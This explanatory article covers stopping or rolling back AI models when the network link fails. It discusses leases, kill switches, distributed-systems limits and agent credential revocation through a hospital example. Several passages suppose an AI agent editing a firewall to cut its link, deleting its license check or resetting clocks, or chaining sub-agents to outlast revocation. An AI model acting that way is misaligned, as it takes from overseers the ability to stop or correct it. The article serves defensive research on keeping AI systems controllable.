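# Shutting down and rolling back AI systems that have lost their network connection

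## Shutdown, rollback and the ways a connection can break

Shutting down an AI system means stopping it. Rolling it back means returning it to an earlier version of its model or software. Operators usually do either remotely, by sending a command over a network to a machine in a data center, factory or hospital. If the network fails, the command does not arrive and the machine keeps running. Engineers call this kind of break a partition, meaning that the machines on both sides still work but cannot exchange messages.

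Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, which hold everything the model has learned. To use the model, a computer loads the weights into memory and calculates a response to each input, a step called inference. Inference requires chips, electricity and the weights, but no connection to the company that trained the model, so a copy on a machine with its own power supply can keep responding for as long as the hardware lasts.

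Large computing services separate the machines that do the work from those that command them. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* calls these the data plane and the control plane, terms borrowed from network routers. The data plane does the main job, such as moving packets or running a server, while the control plane creates, changes and deletes the resources that do it. In an AI service, the data plane runs inference, and the control plane issues orders to start, stop or replace a model.

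Control planes have more components than data planes, so AWS engineers expect them to fail more often. AWS's *Static stability* describes their solution, in which the data plane keeps its existing state and continues working when the control plane fails. This is the right choice for a web shop or a payment system, but the wrong one for a model that somebody urgently wants to stop, because the machine will keep following the last instruction it received, which was to run.

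### Stopping, suspending, throttling and rolling back

Every system has an authorizer, who decides whether it may run. This could be the developer, the operator or perhaps a regulator. The authorizer's bluntest command is a stop order, a message telling a running system to halt. Suspending also halts the model but keeps everything needed to resume. Throttling leaves the model running but caps how much anyone can use it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of four large providers and found such caps at all of them. Anthropic's, for example, range from 50 to 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the customer's tier.

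A rollback needs a sound earlier version that somebody has kept. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023) lists restrictions a developer can place on a model after release. One is to withdraw one or more previous versions along with the current one, when nobody knows whether going back would solve the problem. Later items on the list include cutting the power to part of a data center and destroying the model's data.

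Whatever method the authorizer uses, the system stops some time after the decision to stop it. This delay is the overrun, and a network partition can make it very long.

A machine that obeys orders from a network also has to tell real orders from forged ones. A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A nonce is a number used only once. The machine puts a new one in each request, and the authorizer signs a reply that contains it. If an attacker resends an approval recorded last month, the machine rejects it because it contains the wrong number. Attestation is a signed report from a machine's hardware stating which software the machine is running. A vendor can demand this report before it releases the key to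 encrypted weights.

Of these tools, signatures are the most widely used. Ansari found that Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning so that their servers can recognize it when a customer's software sends it back. None of the four providers offers customers attestation of inference through its model interface, although the hardware for it is on the market. Nonces require a round trip, so a machine that has lost its link cannot use them, although it can still check the signature on an old message.

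### How a developer stops a hosted model

Most people use hosted models. The weights stay in data centers run by the developer or a cloud company. Customers send requests to a network address, called an endpoint, with a key that identifies their account. The developer can close the endpoint, revoke keys or send the traffic to a different model. Customers never hold the weights, so they can't keep running the model themselves.

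The US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its others running.

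The outage tracker IsDown kept copies of the public notices. Its *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records Anthropic's notice at 00:50 on 13 June, and its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records one from AWS at 01:26. The times appear to be in UTC, which would put the notices about three and a half and four hours after the letter. Access may have ended somewhat earlier. AWS, which resells the models, revoked access in all its regions at Anthropic's request, so even this stop depended on a second company receiving a message and acting on it. Claude Marketplaces, a site for users of the models, reported that requests to Fable 5 returned errors and that new sessions fell back to another model.

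Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company ended the suspension. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. The cloud resellers were to follow separately.

The order also shows how a shutdown can affect more users when a company lacks information about them. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company throttles a misused model for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. That works if the company already knows who those customers are. Anthropic did not know which of its users were foreign nationals, so all of its users lost access to the models.

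OpenAI's best-known rollback took longer than the June suspension. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this removed much of the harm. On Monday they began moving traffic back to the previous version. OpenAI still had that version and fully controlled the machines, but the move took around 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable.

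People can also intervene at points other than access and traffic. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options into levels, from chips and power supplies up to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has its own "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions, such as blocking one network address or disconnecting many, or disconnecting a single chip in a data center or the whole building.

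Feldgoise and colleagues write that before ordering a shutdown, officials may have to work out where the incident is coming from and which intervention would end it with the least disruption. They also need to know who owns that intervention, how to contact the owner, and how to verify that it worked. A partition interferes most with contact and verification.

### Who can reach the machine

When a model runs outside the developer's data centers, other people control whether it is switched off. In edge deployment, the model runs on a device such as a car or a camera. In on-premises deployment, it runs on machines in the customer's facility. An air-gapped system is permanently disconnected from outside networks. A developer that releases open weights publishes the model file for anyone to download.

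| Deployment | Where the model runs | Who can reach the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Data centers of the developer or a cloud company | The developer and the cloud company |
| Edge | A device in the field | Whoever holds the device; the maker, when the device connects |
| On-premises | The customer's servers | The customer's staff; the vendor, over a link the customer allows |
| Air-gapped | The customer's servers, with no outside link | People on site only; a vendor has to send a person or a storage device |
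| Open-weight | Any machine with a copy | That machine's owner; the developer may not know it exists |

The categories overlap, since a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own servers or keep a commercial one behind an air gap, but the table shows why advice about kill switches varies so much. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall, for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), that a local cutoff is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable." He thought doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. The effect of a local cutoff also depends on which cable is unplugged. Disconnecting a hosted model from the network ends the service, because all its users reach it over that network. If an on-premises server is disconnected from the internet, everyone in the building can still use the model, and only the vendor is shut out.

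Open-weight models are harder to control. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that a developer serves through an interface it controls, and call the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. Ansari similarly argues that outside parties have no shared means of observing an open-weight model when it runs on a private machine with no network supervisor.

### What breaks the connection

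The familiar cause of a lost connection is an accident, such as an excavator cutting a cable, a router failing, or someone mistyping a firewall rule. An outside attacker can also break the connection on purpose, by jamming a radio link or flooding it with traffic, and may do so to keep a compromised model running after its developer has noticed the compromise.

The owner of the machine can also cut the link, and may have legitimate reasons. An analysis in Lawfare explains that Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act rests on the concern that a provider subject to US law must obey US orders regardless of its contracts. The June 2026 suspension gave foreign customers a recent example of this. A customer who fears such an order has a motive to run the model where no foreign company can switch it off. Others want to stop paying, or to use a model in ways the vendor forbids. Ansari rated twenty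 ways of governing models in use, including off-switches, against different opponents. Ansari rated seventeen of them inadequate against a state running the model itself, and the other three only partly effective.

The AI system itself might break the link. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, notes that off-switches face an added difficulty when systems act to prevent people from shutting them down. An agent, a model that takes actions through software tools, could easily break the link if an administrator had given it permission to edit the firewall.

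Finally, incident responders often disconnect a machine deliberately to keep an intruder or a misbehaving program from spreading. This is usually sensible, but it also closes the route the vendor would have used to send a stop order or a repaired version. The *Singapore Consensus* lists isolating compromised components while keeping critical functions running as an open problem.

All of these breaks can look the same to the machine, because in each case messages stop arriving. The cause matters because it determines how long the silence lasts. Nobody wants an accidental outage, so someone works to end it. A deliberate cut lasts until whoever made it chooses to end it or is overruled. Two events on Anthropic's service in June 2026 give a sense of scale, though neither was a partition. An unplanned fault in Opus 4.8 lasted 42 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus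 4.8* (2026). The deliberate suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days and ended only after the government had lifted its order.

Accidental and deliberate outages also differ in timing. A link that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If the outages are accidents unrelated to anything the vendor does, a stop order sent at a random moment has a one in a thousand chance of failing because the link is down, and the vendor can send it again later. Someone who wants the model to keep running will time the outage to block the order, so the chance of failure can approach one however reliable the link is over the year. Real accidents fall somewhere in between, since a bad software update can damage the model and the network connection at the same time.

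Who can help also depends on why the connection was lost. After an accident, staff on site will normally switch the machine off if the vendor phones and asks them to. If the owner cut the connection, those staff may be keeping the model running.

### A hospital and its vendor

We will use one example throughout. A hospital runs a vendor's model on its own servers, where it reads emergency scans and moves the most urgent to the front of the doctors' queue. One night the link to the vendor drops, and nobody yet knows why. The next morning the vendor discovers that the installed version ranks some life-threatening bleeds as routine. The overrun begins when the vendor decides, immediately after this discovery, that the model must stop.

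The vendor's shutdown order cannot arrive over the broken link. Unless someone reaches the hospital another way, the model stops only if the vendor built in a mechanism that stops it without an order, such as a permission that expires.

Early chatbots were easy to withdraw because little depended on them yet. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its Tay bot after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days. Withdrawing a model is harder once a hospital has rearranged its night shift around it. The scans still need reading if the model stops, and a sudden halt could harm patients whom the faulty version would have ranked correctly.

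OpenAI needed a day to return a model to a sound version on machines it controlled. To do the same without a connection, the hospital needs an older copy already on site and software that will load it. It also needs a way to learn that the older copy does not have the same fault, but it can't reach the people who could tell it.

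## Why a stop order cannot be guaranteed across a broken link

The hospital's vendor has decided that its model must stop, but the link is down. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied whether more retries and confirmations can solve this problem, and they have proved that no scheme for exchanging messages can do everything the vendor wants.

### The two generals

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes a problem it credits to the database researcher Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and they can communicate only through a messenger, who usually takes an hour to cross but may get lost or captured.

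General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A won't attack without knowing that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. The generals never attack, even if every message arrives.

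The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some plans work, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general must attack whether or not that message arrives. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needs the fewest. The minimum also cannot be zero, because B would then never have heard of the attack.

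The vendor and the hospital could face the same problem over an intermittent link. Suppose the vendor will stop the model only if extra radiologists are coming in to sort the queue by hand, and the hospital will call them in only if the model is certain to stop. No exchange of messages can make both sides certain. An ordinary stop order is easier because the vendor doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. It can resend the order until one copy gets through, and this fails only if the link stays down.

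Halpern and Moses traced the generals' difficulty to the need for common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one level of this knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* restates their general result that, where delivery is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without any messages. The generals could have used this exception by agreeing, before they separated, to attack at dawn on Friday. If their clocks matched, they would have needed no messenger. A permission with an end date likewise needs no message to end it, because the vendor and the hospital both know the date from the start.

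### The CAP theorem

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch proved this in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, and engineers call the result the CAP theorem.

In the proof, a service is consistent if every operation seems to happen at a single instant, so anyone who reads a value after somebody has finished changing it gets the new value. It is available if every request that reaches a working machine gets a response. It tolerates partitions if both properties still hold when the network loses any number of messages.

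Suppose a service has all three properties, its machines are split into two groups, and the network loses every message between the groups. A client asks a machine in one group to change a stored value from "run" to "stop". Because the service is available, the change succeeds. Another client then asks a machine in the other group for the value. That machine must also respond, and it has received exactly the same messages as if nobody had changed the value, so it responds "run". The service is therefore inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption.

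Suppose the hospital's link is down on two nights. On the first, the vendor finds the fault and decides that the model must stop. On the second, it finds nothing and is happy for the model to run. No message gets through on either night, so the server has the same information both times and does the same thing, which is wrong on one of the nights.

| What the vendor has decided | If the server keeps running | If the server halts |
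|---|---|---|
| The model must stop | Overrun | Correct |
| The model may run | Correct | Needless outage |

During a network partition, no system can both obey every stop decision immediately and keep running whenever it has permission. Having the server choose at random would only change how often it runs after a stop decision and how often it stops while it still has permission to run.

Consistency and availability are each easy to achieve alone. Gilbert and Lynch point out that a service that ignores every request is perfectly consistent, and one that always returns the initial value is perfectly available. A model that never runs is the equivalent of the first service, and a model that never stops is the equivalent of the second.

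They also proved that giving every machine a clock does not remove the limit, although it helps. If every message either arrives within a known time or never arrives, a machine can send a request, wait for the longest possible round trip, and detect a lost message if no reply has come. It still lacks the information the reply would have contained, but it can switch to a behavior its designers chose in advance for this situation.

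Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, objected that people draw conclusions about databases from the theorem too quickly, and doubted its value for judging trade-offs in practical systems. The shutdown version is just as easy to overstate, because it depends heavily on the words "at once" and "whenever". A designer who can accept some delay in stopping, or some needless downtime, can choose between them.

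Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021) expressed that choice mathematically in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem*. They treated a partition as infinite network delay and derived an equation relating delay to inconsistency and unavailability. As delay grows without limit, inconsistency, unavailability or both must too. They also built two ways of coordinating machines. One kept inconsistency below a chosen value but let unavailability grow without limit during a partition, and the other did the reverse.

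In a shutdown, inconsistency is the time a model keeps running after the vendor orders it to stop, and unavailability is the time it stands idle when the vendor would have let it run. Suppose the hospital's permission lasts 24 hours and the vendor renewed it just before the link failed. The model can then overrun a stop order by at most a day, but a week's outage leaves it idle for six days, even if nothing was wrong with it.

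Designers of software for AI agents face the same choice. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) considers an authority that confirms a revocation only after cancelling every agent's copy of the permission. If even one agent is offline, the process either hangs or fails open, leaving that agent with its permission.

### Dead, slow or cut off

The vendor can't see what the server is doing, either. Many systems send heartbeats, regular messages showing that a machine is running and reachable. If the heartbeats stop, the vendor can't tell whether the machine has failed, slowed down or lost its connection.

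*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers a group of processes, or running programs, that must all settle on the same value, zero or one. The processes have no synchronized clocks, and there is no limit on how slow a process or message can be. The paper proves that under these conditions, no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process might die without warning. Loosely, the others can't distinguish a dead process from a slow one, so they may wait for it forever.

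The proof assumes that every message eventually arrives, so it doesn't cover a partition, which is a harder case. Fischer and colleagues also cautioned that their result does not rule out solutions in practice, where engineers can make more realistic assumptions about timing.

Jim Gray described the third possibility in Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers. In his example, two computers provide a service together, and the phone line between them breaks. Both still work, but each treats the other as down and takes charge, so a customer could collect $10 from each.

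Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied whether processes can reach agreement when they can only guess which of them have crashed. In the scheme they outline, every process regularly tells the others that it is alive. If a process is silent for a set time, each of the others adds it to a list of suspects. If a message from it then arrives, they take it off their lists and allow it more time in future. These guesses can be wrong repeatedly. Chandra and Toueg proved that the processes can still reach agreement if most of them are working and the guesses eventually become good enough. Every crashed process must end up permanently on some working process's list, and at least one working process must end up on none of the lists. They too assume reliable channels, so their guarantee does not cover a partition.

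An older system called Isis, which Chandra and Toueg also describe, took a blunter approach. If it wrongly marked a process as crashed, it forced the process to crash, which made the label correct. An expiring permission can work similarly over a broken link. If the server halts within a day of its last renewal, the vendor can wait a day and then know that the model has stopped, without hearing from the hospital.

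This reasoning covers the model on the server, but an AI agent may have started work elsewhere. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an operator who receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's credential and sees its program exit. A task the agent had already queued can still run. In their tests, a scheduled action went ahead when the operator relied on cancellation alone, but failed when the system also blocked expired authority where the action would take effect.

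Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore has three possible verdicts: stopped, not stopped and indeterminate. A timeout or partition never counts as proof of a shutdown, though an expiry can count as evidence that one part of the system has closed. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent's silence could even start new work, if someone has configured a program to begin a task when the agent's regular signal stops.

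### The argument for permission that expires

The case for expiring permission combines these results with a fact about who controls the link:

1. A stop order works only if it reaches the machine.
2. Whoever controls the link can prevent the order from arriving.
3. A machine that receives nothing cannot distinguish a blocked order from one that nobody sent.
4. If the machine runs until somebody tells it to stop, that party can therefore keep it running.
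5. If the machine instead stops unless somebody renews its permission, blocking messages cannot keep it running.

The second premise varies from case to case. An outside attacker may control one link and have no access to another, but the owner controls all of them because every cable and antenna ends in the owner's building.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI chips that enforce rules about their own use. It calls a license that expires "the only reliable way to implement any kind of remote 'off switch'", because the owner controls what information reaches the device. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a dead man's switch, which turns a chip off unless it keeps receiving approval, because there is "not a reliable way to send an 'off' signal" to a chip that is offline, shielded and hidden in an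 unknown location.

The vendor could hide a stop order in ordinary encrypted traffic so that the owner couldn't pick it out, but the owner could still cut off all traffic. If the model works without any, the order has failed. If it doesn't, the model already depended on regular messages from outside, which amounts to a permission that expires. For example, Petrie and colleagues describe a device that must contact trusted landmarks to confirm its location, so whoever runs the landmarks could disable the device by refusing to answer. These limits apply only to remote shutdown, since someone inside the building may be able to cut the power.

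With expiring permission, the owner also needs the renewal to arrive, whereas an owner has a reason to block a stop order. In Petrie's design, the chip's request for approval would probably travel through its owner, who has no reason to drop it.

A designer can use both methods. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent in charge of others pass a shutdown on to them. It also recommends a time limit for each agent, so that an agent that loses its supervisor shuts down by itself.

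The drawback is that anyone who can break the link can now stop the system. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) describes a design that blocks all of an agent's actions once too much time has passed since its last approval. It acknowledges that an attacker who maintains a partition could halt every agent in the affected area. A hospital might reasonably fear such a halt more than an overrun.

### Redundant links

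The vendor could also install more links. Suppose the hospital has three, each down 1 percent of the time, or nearly four days a year. If they fail independently, all three are down together one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about half a minute a year. The extra links are therefore well worth having as protection against independent accidents.

Real links often share causes of failure. Suppose a tenth of each link's downtime comes from events that take out all three, such as a power cut, a digger hitting the trench that holds all the cables, or a bad firewall update. The hospital is then cut off at least 0.1 percent of the time, a thousand times the first estimate. That is no better than a single link that works 99.9 percent of the time.

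The size of the shared part may be unknown. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* similarly notes that in the situations the two generals story represents, it is often hard to assign a probability to losing a message. Even *Circumventing the CAP Theorem with Open Æthernet* (2026) accepts that cable cuts, power isolation and physical separation remain possible.

Extra routes can also help against an outside attacker who cannot block all of them, which is why *Ethical Hyper-Velocity* recommends them. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which would leave time to restore contact by satellite or by carrying a storage device to the site.

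None of this ensures that a stop order arrives if the hospital wants to keep its model. Staff can unplug three cables almost as easily as one, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. Redundant links are more useful for delivering renewals, because the hospital wants those to arrive.

### What a local monitor can detect

A monitor on the hospital's own server could stop the model without any message from outside. It might feed the model old scans with known diagnoses every hour, for example, and halt it if the rankings came out wrong. This could catch the fault before the vendor did.

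But a local monitor cannot detect a decision made elsewhere. If the vendor discovers the fault by comparing results from dozens of hospitals, the discovery changes nothing on this hospital's server. The US government's order to suspend Fable 5 is a clearer case. It concerned who could use the model, so it would not have triggered a monitor that checked only for faulty answers. The hospital's monitor could halt the model after a long enough silence from the vendor, but then it would be enforcing an expiring permission.

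### A check the owner cannot remove

An expiring permission works only if something on the machine checks it and blocks the model from running without it. That check runs on hardware the owner controls. An owner with full access to the software could delete the check, set the clock back so the permission never expires, or copy unencrypted weights to a machine without a check. An AI agent with administrator rights might be able to do the same.

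Petrie's proposal makes the check hard to remove by spreading it across thousands of small circuits that the chip needs for its ordinary work. Petrie and colleagues would put the chip in an enclosure that wipes its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. This protection matters when the owner is trying to defeat the check. If the link has failed by accident, or an attacker outside the hospital can only block messages, an ordinary program that checks the date may be enough.

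## Permission that expires unless renewed

Computer scientists use the word "lease" for a permission that expires. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. Keeping a copy saved time, but the copy went out of date if somebody changed the original.

The server therefore attached a lease to each copy, promising not to change the file without the workstation's approval for a set period, such as ten seconds. During that period, the workstation could use its copy without checking with the server. Afterward it had to renew the lease, and it received the new version if there was one. Before changing a file, the server requested approval from every workstation with a current lease. If one didn't reply, the server waited for that lease to expire, so a broken link could delay the change by at most ten seconds.

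A lease on the hospital's model could work like this:

1. The hospital's server sends the vendor a request containing a nonce and the version number of its model.
2. If the vendor is happy for that version to run, it signs a license containing the nonce and the length of the lease, such as 24 hours.
3. The hospital's server checks the signature and runs the model. It requests a new license every hour, so a few lost messages do no harm.
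4. If 24 hours pass without a new license, the server stops the model or switches to some reduced service.

The vendor stops the model by declining to sign the next license. It can't shorten a license it has already signed unless a message gets through. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes the same restriction in a Google service, whose main server can extend a lease but never shorten it.

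The restriction limits how quickly control can be tightened in an emergency. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI chip could block itself unless it installs a firmware update every three months, and that the authorities could shorten this interval if necessary. A chip that lost its connection before hearing about the shorter interval could still run for up to three months before blocking itself.

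### The longest possible overrun

The overrun is longest when the link fails just after a renewal, because the model then keeps running for the full license length L, as measured by the hospital server's clock.

If the server's clock runs slow by a fraction r, it counts only 1 − r seconds for every real second. It therefore reaches L after L / (1 − r) of real time. The model may also be partway through a job when the lease ends. If finishing that job takes a time w, then:

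Longest overrun = L / (1 − r) + w

For a 24-hour lease and a clock that loses one second in 10,000 (r = 0.0001), the first term is 86,400 / 0.9999, or about 86,408.6 seconds, which is 8.6 seconds longer than a day. Ordinary clocks are more accurate than this. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the drift of a common quartz clock as 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. If nobody tampers with the clock, nearly all of the overrun comes from the lease length the vendor chose.

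The formula assumes that the server starts counting no later than the moment the vendor signs. If the server started counting when the license arrived, an owner could hold a license back for a week and then load it. Starting the count when the server sends its request prevents this, because the request always comes before the signature. The nonce prevents the owner from using one license to answer a later request.

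Only some clock errors are dangerous. Gray and Cheriton point out that a lease fails if the holder's clock runs slow or the authorizer's clock runs fast. In the second case, the vendor would conclude too early that the model had stopped. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals. The two clocks don't have to show the same time if the license states a duration instead of a date, but there must be a known limit on how fast they drift.

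Because the hospital's server renews its permission every hour, it always has between 23 and 24 hours left when a partition begins. A decision to stop the model during the partition will therefore usually take most of a day to work, which is close to the worst case. If the server renewed only at the last minute, the average delay would fall to about 12 hours, but a short outage at the wrong moment would then stop a healthy model.

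### Measuring a lease when the owner might cheat

If the owner stops the clock, r equals 1 and the overrun has no limit. The choice of clock therefore depends on whether the vendor trusts the hospital.

| What the lease counts | How an owner could extend it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the computer's ordinary clock | Set the clock back, or connect it to a false time source | Time, if the owner is honest |
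| Time on a secure clock inside a protected chip | Break into the chip | Time |
| Operations, such as scans read | Restore an old copy of the counter | The number of operations, but not how long they take |

Clocks can also go wrong by accident. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, warns that a computer's clock can jump forward by several minutes, or backward, when an administrator or a time server corrects it. Most computers also have a counter that measures time since the last restart and never goes backward. A lease could use this counter if every restart ended the lease. A power failure during a network outage would then stop the model until the connection returned.

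A secure clock avoids this if it has its own battery. If the battery dies, the chip can't measure how long it was off, so a cautious design would treat the lease as expired.

Permission can also expire after a set number of operations, which requires no clock. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (OpenID Foundation, 2025) suggests this for AI agents because a fast agent can do a lot of damage before a time limit runs out. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* tests the idea in a simulation where an agent performs 100 operations per unit of time and has its permission revoked at the start. A lease of 60 time units allowed 6,000 unauthorized operations, while a limit of 50 operations allowed 50.

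The size of that gap follows from the settings, since 100 × 60 is 6,000, and a lease of half a time unit would have matched the budget. The budget sets the same limit at any speed, which is the more useful result. If the agent doubled its speed, it would do twice the damage under a time lease but no more under the budget. The advantage disappeared in a second simulation with much slower agents, where the budget allowed an average of 32 unauthorized operations and the time lease allowed 30.

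A budget still works during a partition, because the agent can use it up but can't get a new one. However, it doesn't limit how harmful each operation is, so a compromised agent could save its last 50 operations for the worst things it can do. The budget also applies to each permission separately, so an agent with ten permissions and 50 operations on each could perform 500 operations in total.

A budget could also let the hospital's license last too long. If the model reads 200 scans a day, a license for 500 scans lasts two and a half days, but on a spare server that nobody uses, it never runs out, and the faulty model could start work a year later. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) defines leases by a budget of protected actions, but notes that a designer could add a deadline. A license that ends at whichever limit comes first would handle both the fast agent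 and the idle server.

The counter needs protection as well. If it is stored on an ordinary disk, the owner can copy the disk, use the model and then restore the copy, which returns the counter to its earlier value. The counter has to be in hardware that cannot reverse the count, as in proposals for AI chips that count their own computation.

### Fencing tokens

A program can act after its lease ends even if its clock is accurate and its owner is honest. Suppose it checks the lease, finds two seconds left, and then freezes because the computer is reclaiming unused memory or an administrator has suspended it. By the time it resumes, the lease may have ended, but its next instruction is still to act. Kleppmann writes that such pauses have sometimes lasted several minutes, and that the database HBase used to have this bug. Checking the lease again just before acting doesn't solve the problem,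 because the program can freeze between the check and the action.

Network delays can cause the same problem. A program might send a request before its lease expires, but the request might arrive afterward. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

The solution is for the resource being accessed to check each request. Each new lease comes with a fencing token, a number higher than the one before. In Kleppmann's example, one program gets a lease with token 33 and freezes. Its lease expires, and a second program gets token 34 and uses it to write to a storage server. When the first program resumes and tries to write with token 33, the server rejects the request because it has already accepted a write with token 34.

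Chubby has a similar mechanism, which Burrows calls a sequencer. Some older services can't check sequencers, so Chubby also offers a cruder protection, which Burrows calls imperfect. If a program disappears while holding a lock, other programs must wait up to a minute before taking it, which gives late messages time to arrive.

Shutting down a model is harder than the situation in Kleppmann's example, because there may be no second program. If the vendor refuses to renew token 33, the storage server never receives token 34, so it goes on accepting 33 until someone configures it to reject that number.

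That message can arrive only if the resource is on the vendor's side of the partition. The hospital's scan queue is in the same building as the model, so the vendor can't reach either of them. The queue could still compare the license's end date with its own clock. This would catch a model that had frozen and then resumed after the license expired, but not a hospital that had set back both the queue's clock and the model's.

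Suppose the model is an agent that also orders supplies from an outside company. While the hospital is cut off, the agent can't place orders, but the vendor can still tell the company to reject token 33. When the link comes back, the company will refuse any orders the agent has saved up, because they carry the old token.

### Agents and their sub-agents

An AI agent can start other agents to help with a task. It usually gives each one a credential derived from its own, which works as a digital pass that gives access to particular services. Deochake describes a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software and then begins producing faulty code. The operator shuts the assistant down, but the sub-agents' credentials are valid for an hour, so they keep installing the faulty code until the credentials expire.

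A chain of agents can keep running for longer than a single lease after the operator stops renewing permission. Suppose every new credential lasts an hour from when an agent creates it. An agent could create a sub-agent just before its own credential expired, and the sub-agent could do the same. A chain of four agents could then run for nearly four hours after the operator last renewed the first credential.

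*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) prevents this by forbidding a sub-agent from extending the permission it inherits. If no credential can outlast the one it came from, the limit is one hour however long the chain is. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, enforces the rule cryptographically, so a credential with a later expiry than its parent's fails verification. Its credentials for short-lived sub-agents typically last minutes, and the paper recommends using credentials that last less than an hour over building a system to revoke them.

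Deochake's own design uses a much shorter lease. The parent agent signs a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and each sub-agent must attach a recent one whenever it uses a service. The service rejects heartbeats more than 30 seconds old. It can check them without contacting anyone, using only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop, and every sub-agent loses access within 40 seconds plus any difference between the clocks.

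In tests, the longest delay was 39.2 seconds, compared with 3,600 seconds for a one-hour credential. Deochake also ran five AI workers and killed their parent. With ordinary credentials, the workers made 175 more tool calls in the next 45 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. With a faster heartbeat setting, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then stopped. In another test, killing the agent at the top of a four-level group shut out the other 48 agents within 16 seconds.

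The comparison with a one-hour credential overstates the design's advantage, because a 40-second credential would have had the same limit. The real advantage is that very short leases add little overhead, since one signed message of 168 bytes serves all the sub-agents, whether there are ten or ten thousand.

Services could instead check online whether a credential has been revoked. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares credentials that expire after five minutes with a method in which the service checks the whole chain of credentials, back to the original, each time an agent uses one. Checking the chain reveals a revocation almost immediately but requires a connection. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes revocation as "largely unsolved" in systems that pass on credentials offline.

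A sub-agent can work for more than one parent. According to *VERA* (2026), a sub-agent should stay active after one parent is cancelled if it still has authority from somewhere else. Zhu and Wang require each task to pass a new authorization check before it moves to the remaining parent, because otherwise the sub-agent could finish the cancelled parent's work under the other parent's name. Zhu and Wang also show that an operator can't confirm a shutdown by checking that each service's queue is empty. One service might have just sent a task that another has not yet received, in which case both queues are empty but the task will still run.

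An overrun can also have legal consequences. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which revoking an agent cancels every credential derived from it, and a device out of contact loses its authority when it reaches limits set in advance. Other companies would refuse to deal with the agent once they learn of the revocation or its credentials expire. Until then, Blycha and colleagues note, the owner may be bound by deals the agent makes with people who act in good faith and don't know its authority has ended.

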